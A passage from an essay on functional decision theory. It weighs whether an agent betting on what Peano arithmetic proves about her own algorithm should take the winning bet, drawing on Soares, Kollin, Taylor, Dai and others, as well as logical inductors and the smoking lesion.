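| It is the opposite of the supposed output | $10 | −$10 |

Common sense rules out the last row. It is hard to think of a question that would lead us to suppose that PA gets f's output wrong whatever f returns. In Newcomb's problem, common sense similarly rules out supposing that an exact simulation of the agent does the opposite of what she does. So the participant is right that a vague rule can exclude answers. But the first two rows both remain, and the best bet differs between them, so Kollin's complaint is justified in this case.

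A bookmaker could also take advantage of an agent whose graph depends on how the question is worded. If he describes the bet as about what her algorithm returns, she lets P vary, takes Bet 2 and wins $1. If he describes it as about the theorems of PA, she might hold P fixed, take Bet 1 and lose $1. The payoffs are the same either way, so the wording alone has cost her $2.

To prevent this, her standards would have to ensure that whenever she chooses, she asks what her algorithm should return. Whatever is *about* that output would then vary with it, however anyone described the bet. This would put P downstream and leave PA's consistency upstream. The result is less clear if P refers to program number 4,817 by its code, since P would then be about a program and would not mention the agent.

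### Does FDT give any verdict without a rule?

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks the lack of a rule is fatal to FDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that FDT has no real content, because there is no fact about how one function would behave if another had a different output. Even in Newcomb's problem, the predictor probably doesn't run exactly the agent's algorithm, so to reach a verdict the agent needs to know what the predictor's algorithm would have returned in the impossible situation where her own returned something else. On this view, FDT gives no advice unless the predictor simulates her exactly.

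Bentham's Bulldog argues that the obvious repair, using correlations between algorithms, fails. Suppose the predictor just looks for a gene that makes people likely to two-box. An agent who learned that her algorithm one-boxes would become more confident that she lacked the gene and that the box was full. She would therefore one-box, although FDT is supposed to ignore correlations of this kind. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help, because we could add an algorithm that checks for the gene.

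This argument works against a test that uses only raw correlation, but Hebbar's test also uses conditional independence. Once we know whether the agent has the gene, her output gives no further information about the prediction. This implies that the gene is a common cause of both, so an agent who cuts the arrows into her output will two-box. If the predictor simulates her, her output is still informative about the prediction after we know her genes, and she will one-box.

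Bentham's Bulldog also borrows an example from the philosopher William MacAskill. A foreign calculator is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, but if it means the opposite, the two calculators run the same algorithm. MacAskill concludes that there is no objective fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm.

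The bet on arithmetic avoids this problem because P is about the exact algorithm the agent runs, so nobody has to decide whether two algorithms are similar enough. FDT's definition still doesn't yield a verdict, so the charge is right about this case, but for a reason unrelated to comparing programs.

Stuart Armstrong accepts that FDT is underdefined and offers a pragmatic version that avoids asking whether two algorithms are the same. The agent first works out which act CDT recommends and how much she would expect to get from it. She then looks for processes in the world that match her own decision process once their inputs and outputs are relabelled, using the ordinary methods for checking whether two programs do the same job. If she can do better by exploiting a match, she does so, and otherwise she follows CDT. MacAskill's calculators match each other because switching the minus signs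 turns one's outputs into the other's. The gene doesn't match anything in the agent's decision process.

A machine that searches for PA's proof about the agent would match, since it always prints the bet her algorithm returns. But if we follow Armstrong's steps literally, she may still choose badly. If she is 90% confident of P, CDT values Bet 1 at $8.90. Exploiting the match can get her only $1, so she sticks with CDT, takes Bet 1 and loses $1. She would switch to Bet 2 only if her confidence in P were below 2/11 (about 18%). The natural correction is to evaluate both bets assuming the match holds, which gives −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2.

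With this correction, the pragmatic version does rather well. If a machine settles the bet by finding the proof, the agent exploits the match and takes Bet 2. If the bookmaker settles it by watching which bet she takes, even CDT recommends Bet 2. She never has to decide whether P depends on her output, because she only considers the physical process that determines her payment. This doesn't show which arithmetical facts depend on which, but the agent may not need to know that.

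Yudkowsky replies differently to such charges, arguing that CDT also takes the structure of a problem as given. CDT itself doesn't specify which causal arrows to draw. The two theories' positions still differ somewhat because, as Kocurek reports, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there are methods for discovering causal structure but none for discovering what depends on what under an impossible supposition.

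One defender of FDT doubts that the causal problem is so much easier. A robot that repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact simulation of itself would find that the other player cooperated whenever it did. The robot might find it easier to infer that it controls the other player directly than to work out that the two are running on separate computers. Standard methods for finding causes would then give it something like FDT's graph by accident.

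FDT's supporters argue that CDT also requires agents to suppose impossible things, because a CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same. Bentham's Bulldog quotes Schwarz's answer that when we suppose an agent takes one box, we naturally suppose that her decision function outputs one-boxing too. Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms all formulated CDT without appealing to impossible propositions. Bentham's Bulldog adds that CDT doesn't hold initial conditions fixed, so it never has to combine them with an act they rule out. However, the versions of CDT that Ahmed attacks do hold them fixed. Suzie runs into difficulty because she holds the distant past fixed, although in a deterministic world it rules out one of her two acts.

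In ordinary cases, though, a causal decision theorist has an advantage. If two people disagree about whether the knob on a gas grill affects the flame, they can turn the knob and look. But nobody can make f return something else and then check whether P has changed. An FDT agent can rely only on the patterns in her own uncertainty, and she loses those once she has worked out what f returns, unless she can somehow forget it.

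## Can an agent control its output without changing the axioms?

A chess program's code and the position on the board together determine its next move, but picking a move doesn't change the code. In an Alignment Forum discussion of Ahmed's bet on the past, a commenter similarly argues that a decision algorithm can't influence its own code but can influence the result it computes. If axioms are related to theorems as code is to results, an FDT agent may be able to choose her output without changing arithmetic.

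### Code and result

On this view, Suzie does not influence the state of the world in the distant past, but she does influence what follows from it, including what her hand does now. The commenter compares her to a person emulated from a stored brain scan, who makes decisions throughout the run without changing the scan.

In the bet on arithmetic, the Peano axioms and the text of the algorithm f correspond to the code. The claim that f returns Bet 2 corresponds to the result, and so, arguably, does P, the claim that PA proves this. An agent who runs f and takes Bet 2 hasn't made any axiom true or false, or turned a false theorem into a true one. The commenter recommends avoiding the word "change" here, because a change takes something from one state to another, and P was never false. Only the agent's knowledge changes, from uncertainty about P to certainty.

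This explains how she can control her output while the axioms stay the same, but not what she should hold fixed when she considers an output that f doesn't return. A chess program avoids this problem because it evaluates moves by the rules of chess, which don't refer to its code. Its model of the board therefore stays consistent when it considers a move it will never make. But an agent betting on what PA proves about f has to include f in her model.

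In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an early work on updateless decision theory, Wei Dai treats the universe as a program that calls the agent as a subroutine. Given an input, the agent reasons about this program, finds every place where it calls the agent with that input, and returns the output that makes the whole run go best. *Controlling Constant Programs* considers world programs whose output is fixed. If the agent's choice determines what such a program returns, the agent controls a mathematical constant.

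The agent in that post reasons with conditionals such as "if I return 2, the world program returns 1000". If the agent won't return 2, this conditional is trivially true, and so is the same conditional with 2000 in place of 1000. But if the agent could prove both, it could also prove that it doesn't return 2, which it normally can't do before it acts. So the consequences of each act look consistent to the agent while it deliberates, though the 5-and-10 problem shows that they can still be wrong.

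Another participant in the discussion of Ahmed's bet asks how far this kind of control extends. In their example, an agent always takes a red box, but a second program checks whether cosmic rays are coming and, if they are, rewrites the agent to take a green box instead. If the agent controls everything its choice reveals, then by taking the red box it controls whether there are cosmic rays. The distinction between code and result seems to rule this out, because the rays determine which code runs, and no run of that code computes them. P looks more like a result, because the most direct derivation of what f returns is a record of f's run.

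### Roads that were always separate

Ahmed thinks the usual picture of a decision as a fork in a road, with one shared past and a branch for each option, is misleading. If determinism is true, a world where Suzie raises her hand differs from one where she lowers it in the unknown causes of her act as well as in its effects. These differences in the past are usually microscopic and nobody cares about them, but in the bet on the past they determine who gets paid. Ahmed thinks Suzie should see herself as choosing which of two separate roads is the actual one, without changing anything on either. P was true all along on one road and false all along on the other.

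The picture fits arithmetic less well. Both of Suzie's roads are possible worlds, but arithmetic is the same in every possible world, so if f returns Bet 2, it does so in all of them.

An agent could say that her roads differ in which algorithm she runs, as some of Kollin's critics suggest, but that doesn't help when P names program number 4,817 by its code. She could instead take the roads to be the situations she can't yet rule out. Before she has worked out what f returns, there are two of these, and all the Peano axioms are true in both. In one, f returns Bet 2 and PA proves that it does, while in the other the same holds for Bet 1. One of these situations is inconsistent, but she doesn't know which until she decides.

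### Making the worse outcome inconsistent

MIRI, the research institute where FDT was developed, published an exchange between Nate Soares and an anonymous reader of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The reader suspects that problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves, because the agent could always do the opposite of what the predictor foresaw. Soares replies that every decision problem has inconsistent branches, because a deterministic agent will take only one of its options, and a sufficiently complete description of its situation contradicts its taking any of the others.

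Soares regards this as the source of an agent's power. A programmer writes an algorithm that models the outcome of each act and returns the act with the best outcome, so that it would be contradictory for the algorithm to return a worse one. Similarly, a programmer writes tax software so that the only consistent way for electricity to flow through the computer completes the tax return.

The termite letter shows what Soares means. There are four combinations of letter or no letter with termites or no termites, and the predictor's accuracy leaves two of them consistent:

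- If the agent would pay, she gets a letter when she has no termites and no letter when she has them.
- If she would refuse, she gets a letter when she has termites and no letter when she doesn't.

She can't control whether the house has termites, only the circumstances in which the letter arrives. Because she would refuse, it is inconsistent for a letter to reach her in a house without termites. The predictor has to imagine that situation to find out what she would do, and sees that she would refuse. She never experiences the contradiction herself. As Soares puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked".

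We can apply the same method to the bet on what PA proves, assuming that PA is consistent:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| f returns Bet 1 | Inconsistent | −$1 |
| f returns Bet 2 | +$1 | Inconsistent |

The agent's decision also determines which of the two remaining cells is consistent. She prefers the one where she wins $1, so f returns Bet 2. The $10 that makes Bet 1 attractive on Kollin's graph appears only in a cell that is inconsistent whatever she does.

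This account still leaves open how an agent should reason about outputs that contradict arithmetic. If f returns Bet 2, then "f returns Bet 1" contradicts arithmetic, whatever we say about P. To fill in the table, the agent has to take the top right cell seriously and dismiss the top left cell, even though both are inconsistent. Soares accepts that any deterministic algorithm must imagine impossibilities when it deliberates, and that the dispute between decision theories is about which ones to imagine.

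Soares denies, however, that a person who one-boxes controls the past. In notes on the subject, Soares distinguishes a whole person from the much smaller decision algorithm inside them. The algorithm may have run earlier, for instance when a predictor reasoned about it, and it controls what comes after each of its runs. The predictor fills box B after one such run, so the algorithm controls what is in the box. It does not control anything that happened before its earliest run.

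Under this rule, Suzie can't control the world of 10 million BC, since nothing was running her algorithm then. The rule doesn't settle the case of P. A theorem doesn't happen before or after anything, so it makes no sense to ask whether f had already run when PA proved something about it.

### Conditioning on the output

If nobody knows which impossibilities an agent should imagine, she might try to decide without imagining any. Kollin, who argues that FDT takes Bet 1, defends a different version of the theory in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*. The agent still evaluates the possible outputs of her algorithm, but she conditions on each output, as EDT conditions on each act, instead of intervening on it. She asks what she would believe if she learned that her algorithm returned Bet 1, and what she would believe if it returned Bet 2 instead.

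Kollin's argument for this version, which doesn't involve Peano arithmetic, starts from the fact that real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory. No two of them are likely to approximate it in exactly the same way. Suppose two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their algorithms are different mathematical functions, so they have different nodes on a dependency graph. If one agent intervenes on her own node, the other player's node doesn't change, so she defects. If she instead conditions on her output, she takes into account that similar algorithms tend to return similar outputs.

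Even a weak correlation between two players' choices may be enough to favor cooperation. Suppose each player gets $1,000,000 if the other cooperates, plus $1,000 for defecting. Let q be the probability that the second player cooperates given that the first does, and r the probability that the second cooperates given that the first defects. The first player's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × q for cooperating and $1,000,000 × r + $1,000 for defecting, so she should cooperate if q is more than a tenth of a percentage point higher than r.

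A reader of Kollin's post objects that it takes the rules of such graphs too seriously. On this view, a logical node is a practical tool for modelling what happens when someone decides, and different agents may reasonably draw different graphs. An agent could then represent two similar algorithms with a single node. That would restore the case for cooperation, but it would again leave open how she should choose her graph.

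Now take an agent who faces the bet on arithmetic and hasn't yet worked out what f returns. She is certain of the Peano axioms and of PA's consistency. She is 90% confident that f returns Bet 2, and she knows that P is true exactly when it does. Her probabilities are these:

| | P is true | P is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| f returns Bet 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| f returns Bet 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

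She conditions on an output by dividing each number in its row by the row's total. Given that f returns Bet 1, the probability of P is 0 ÷ 0.1 = 0, so Bet 1 is worth −$1. Given that f returns Bet 2, the probability of P is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so Bet 2 is worth $1 and she takes it. The probability of each axiom is 1 in both cases.

She would have reached the same values whether she started out 5% or 99.9% confident that f returns Bet 2. She also didn't need to decide whether P depends on f's output or the output depends on P, because conditioning works in both directions. She holds the axioms fixed, varies the theorem, and supposes nothing that she knows to be false. Kollin's argument for Bet 1 therefore applies only to agents who intervene.

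Wei Dai seems to have wanted something similar. A footnote in Kollin's post quotes MIRI's explanation of why it didn't call FDT "updateless decision theory". One reason was that Dai didn't accept FDT's use of causal graphs and hoped that reasoning about impossible suppositions would follow from conditioning under logical uncertainty.

### Uncertainty about what follows from the axioms

The calculation works only if the agent is uncertain about some of what the axioms entail. If the agent were certain of everything they entail, one of the row totals would be 0.

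Schwarz's objection about incoherent probabilities still applies, but the agent was already incoherent before she conditioned on anything, as is anyone who is unsure of the answer to a long sum. The theory needs an account of when such uncertainty is reasonable.

Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductor is the best-known attempt to supply one. It works like a market in which a share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. The share's price, between $0 and $1, is the inductor's probability that the sentence is true. Each day, a theorem-prover adds to the list of proven sentences, and simple trading programs buy and sell shares. The inductor sets the prices so that no trading program that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

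This requirement makes the inductor learn patterns long before it can check the individual cases. For example, if no fast program can find a pattern in the far digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. If it stayed at 20 cents, a program could keep selling shares and profit on average. The inductor also learns how sentences are related. When it can be proved that exactly one of two sentences is true, their prices eventually add up to about $1, even while the inductor can't tell which one is true.

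To take Bet 2, an agent has to be unsure what f returns but confident that the truth of P is correlated with it. She can calculate the probability of P given that f returns Bet 1 by dividing the market price of "f returns Bet 1 and P is true" by the price of "f returns Bet 1".

PA can't prove its own consistency, and a logical inductor that relies on PA's theorems never becomes completely certain of a sentence that PA leaves open. Unlike in the example above, the inductor therefore keeps a small probability that PA proves f returns Bet 2 even though f returns Bet 1. Bet 2 is still better as long as the probability of P given Bet 1 is below 2/11, or about 18%.

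### When the agent knows what she will do

An agent who finishes the calculation and sees that f returns Bet 2 gives probability 0 to "f returns Bet 1", so she can't condition on it without dividing 0 by 0. Any EDT agent who is certain of her act has the same problem, but it is more pressing here because a good reasoner who knows her own code may predict her choice before she makes it.

She could return to what she believed before she did the calculation. Kollin's preferred theory already includes this step, since it evaluates outputs from an earlier point of view, before the agent knew certain facts of logic. She could also follow the chicken rule, so that she is never certain of her output in advance.

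A third reply uses probabilities that approach zero. In *All of Johannes Treutlein's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum comments, Treutlein describes how the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn handles acts of probability zero in games. Spohn replaces the single set of probabilities with a sequence of sets that approaches the players' actual beliefs. Each set in the sequence gives every act a nonzero probability. An act's value is the limit of its values along the sequence.

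An agent could give "f returns Bet 1" a probability of 1%, then 0.01%, then 0.0001% and so on, and keep P false whenever f returns Bet 1. The conditional probability of P is then 0 at every stage, so Bet 1 is worth −$1 in the limit. But other sequences approach the same beliefs. If she assigns half of each probability to cases where P is true, the conditional probability of P stays at one half and Bet 1 is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, so she would take it. To prefer the first sequence, she needs a reason to keep P tied to the output even in cases she has ruled out. FDT needs the same kind of reason for drawing the arrows in its graph.

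A case that Soares uses against EDT also involves this difficulty. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and make it do the opposite of what it would normally do, and it would then have to spend $1,000 at a hospital. The agent knows that it takes the $100 if and only if a ray strikes. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 means a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1. The description of the case is true of this agent, and it gives up $99 for no good reason. A CDT agent takes the $100 without being struck, so the description was never true of it.

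Conditioning on the algorithm's output gives neither result directly. If the algorithm returned "$100", the agent would take $100 when no ray struck and $1 when one did, and the description rules out both. An agent who believes the description must therefore be certain that its algorithm returns "$1", so it has no probabilities conditional on "$100". If it follows the chicken rule, it returns "$100" at once, and the description is false of it too. If it has no such rule, it has only been persuaded of a belief about itself, which it then makes true.

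Some philosophers would object earlier, because they hold that a deliberating agent should treat her act as evidentially independent of the past. If they are right, even an EDT agent two-boxes, and someone who extends the idea to arithmetic should treat f's output as no evidence about P and so take Bet 1. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, discusses the best argument for this view that Ahmed could find. According to this argument, what I will do and what I should do are the same question while I am deliberating. A gambling addict's record of giving in is no reason for him to gamble, so on this view it also has no bearing on whether he will.

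Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express a prediction or an intention, and that the addict should ignore her record only when forming the intention. Schwarz isn't sure about that distinction but rejects the argument anyway. When the addict starts to deliberate, her past is plainly evidence of what she will do. Even at the end of deliberation, if she doubts that she is rational, she may expect to do one thing while thinking she ought to do another. An agent can therefore deliberate about the bet while treating her output as evidence about what PA proves.

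### The smoking lesion

Anyone who adopts EDT's method may also inherit its trouble with the smoking lesion. Suppose the lesion always causes cancer and nothing else does. Smoking is worth 1 to the agent and cancer is worth −100. If 80% of smokers have the lesion and 20% of non-smokers do, an agent who conditions on her act values smoking at 1 − 80 = −79 and abstaining at −20. She therefore abstains, even though abstaining does not lower her risk of cancer.

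If she conditions on her algorithm's output, she may still make the same mistake, depending on how the lesion works. If the lesion bypasses her algorithm and moves her hand towards the cigarettes, her algorithm's output is no evidence about the lesion, so she smokes.

Alternatively, the lesion might work by giving people a craving. She can notice whether she has the craving, and once she knows, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. If 80% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether they smoke or not, then smoking is worth −79 and abstaining is worth −80, so she smokes in this case too. Philosophers call this reply the *tickle defence*, after the tickle of desire she can detect in herself.

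The hard case is a lesion that changes which algorithm she runs and leaves no sign she can notice. Her output is then evidence about the lesion, and if she conditions on it, she abstains. Kollin replies that people should smoke where the tickle defence works, and that where it fails they aren't really making a choice, because they just smoke or don't. This reply is awkward for someone who thinks an algorithm chooses by returning an output, since the agent in the hard case does return one.

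Troll Bridge is the arithmetical version of the hard case, and an agent who conditions does not cross the bridge. Kollin grants that the causal version of the theory is supposed to do better here, but finds it unclear what to conclude. So an agent who conditions takes the winning bet on arithmetic as long as she is uncertain in the right way, but conditioning does not protect her from a proof like the one in Troll Bridge.

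A better answer to the termite letter is for the agent to choose a policy before she knows whether a letter will come. She then refuses to pay, whereas an agent who conditions after reading the letter pays. Suppose there is a 1% chance of termites. If her policy is to pay, she loses $1,000,000 in the 1% of cases with termites and $1,000 in the other 99%, for an average loss of $10,990. If her policy is to refuse, she loses only the $1,000,000 in the 1% of cases with termites, for an average of $10,000. Her policy is no evidence about termites, so conditioning on it doesn't lead her to pay. In Kollin's version of the theory, agents choose policies in this way.

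### Good news or control?

A critic may say that the agent who conditions has only predicted P. When she concludes that f returns Bet 2, she learns the good news that PA proves it, but she hasn't brought that about. Schwarz objects to Dorr's version of CDT for the same reason.

Ahmed can accept the complaint and deny that it matters. On the picture of separate roads, the future is as fixed as the past, and choosing always means settling which road is actual. Soares would insist that news differs from control, because that difference is the reason for refusing to pay when the termite letter arrives. If Soares is right, the agent who conditions makes the right bet on arithmetic for the wrong reason.

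The complaint is weaker for arithmetic than for the past, though. The ancient world came before Suzie's action and caused it, which gives us an independent reason to think she can't control it. P and "f returns Bet 2" have no order in time, and neither causes the other. A critic who accepts that the agent controls what f returns, but says she only predicts P, has to explain why she controls one theorem and not the other when both are true in exactly the same circumstances. If the critic says instead that she controls neither, that rejects FDT altogether and leaves no bet that FDT could win or lose.

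### Beliefs about what my choice implies

Jessica Taylor's *subjective implication decision theory* also avoids impossible suppositions, by changing what the agent believes about herself. Taylor sees nothing in logic that corresponds to intervening on a fact. FDT needs such interventions because it identifies the agent with a computation, which makes her acts facts of logic. In Taylor's theory, the agent believes that she *runs on* a certain computer, C, meaning that her choices and C's always match. She isn't herself a computation, and observation could refute her belief about C. She picks the option that, given her beliefs, implies the largest reward.

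In Taylor's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a second computer, C′, has the same starting state as C and works in the same way. The agent gets 10 if C′ cooperates, plus 1 if C defects. She believes that if she cooperates, C cooperates, and that C′ does whatever C does. Cooperating therefore implies a reward of 10 and defecting implies a reward of 1, so she cooperates. A CDT agent would intervene on C alone and leave C′ as it was.

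In the bet on arithmetic, she can reason in the same way. If she chooses Bet 2, then C returns Bet 2, and so does C's program. PA then proves that the program returns Bet 2, so P is true and she wins $1. If she chooses Bet 1, the corresponding chain ends with her losing $1. She believes each step anyway, and none requires an axiom to fail.

The theory closely resembles EDT, as Taylor came to acknowledge, and an agent following it pays when the termite letter arrives. She can also be misled by spurious proofs of the kind in the 5-and-10 problem unless she follows the chicken rule. She doesn't always stick to her plans, either. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin, asks for $10 on heads, and on tails pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would have handed over the $10. Before the toss, Taylor's agent decides to pay. If she decides only after seeing heads, paying implies a loss of $10 and nothing else,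 so she refuses. Taylor suspects that the remedy is to stop thinking of an agent as having a single line of memories and choices.

Several readers doubted that an agent whom others can predict perfectly has any choice to make. Taylor answers that whether something is already determined depends on the point of view. A predictor who knows the starting state of C can treat the agent's choice as settled, but the agent can't, because she hasn't chosen yet. One reader replies that the predictor's view overrides hers, just as a person who feels like a millionaire isn't one if their bank account is empty. Whichever view is right, the agent can take Bet 2 as long as she can't work out her choice before she makes it.

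### Is the agent an algorithm?

Taylor and FDT's creators disagree about what an agent is. According to Kollin, Scott Garrabrant classifies decision theories by three questions: whether they use conditional probabilities or causal counterfactuals, whether the agent chooses from its present beliefs or from an earlier point of view, and whether the agent is a physical object or an algorithm. In an online exchange with Wei Dai, Anthony DiGiovanni wonders why so many people are confident that an agent is an algorithm.

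DiGiovanni doesn't think the usual example supports the algorithmic view. Most people feel they should cooperate with an exact copy of themselves, but someone who thinks of herself as a physical object can also cooperate if she follows EDT. DiGiovanni regards algorithms as abstractions for describing physical processes, and adds that some versions of the algorithmic view give the wrong answer in Ahmed's bet on the past.

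Dai holds the algorithmic view because it seems to be the only way to make decision theory well defined. An AI that knows its own source code, S, could define the consequences of an act X as whatever follows logically from "S outputs X". It couldn't do the same with a description of itself as a physical object, because even a superintelligence could hardly know its own physical state in every detail. Dai concedes that humans don't know their own source code either, and doesn't know how to apply the theory to them. Dai sees this as a reason to suspect that the algorithmic view might be mistaken.

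DiGiovanni replies that a decision may just be a vague concept, but that we can reason about it anyway. The agent would then ask what to expect if her brain goes through the process she calls "deciding to take Bet 2", given everything else she knows, including how she has been reasoning. The precision Dai wants may also be hard to get, because Dai's AI must work out what follows from "S outputs X" even when S doesn't output X. That requires either a theory of impossible suppositions or uncertainty about its own output.

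An agent who thinks of herself as a physical object can still take Bet 2 if she is confident enough that her brain computes the algorithm the bet is about. Suppose P names program number 4,817, and she is 90% confident that this program returns Bet 2. She thinks there is an 80% chance that her brain computes this program. If it doesn't, she is still 90% likely to take Bet 2, but she learns nothing about P from her choice.

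- Given that she takes Bet 1, the probability of P is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so Bet 1 is worth 0.18 × $10 − 0.82 × $1 = $0.98.
- Given that she takes Bet 2, it is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, so Bet 2 is worth 0.98 × $1 − 0.02 × $10 = $0.78.

She takes Bet 1, and this time she doesn't face a sure loss, because P may well be about somebody else's program. With the other numbers unchanged, she switches to Bet 2 once she is more than 9/11 (about 82%) confident that the program is hers. Few humans could be that confident about any particular program, so the bet that Kollin describes arises mainly for agents that can read their own source code.
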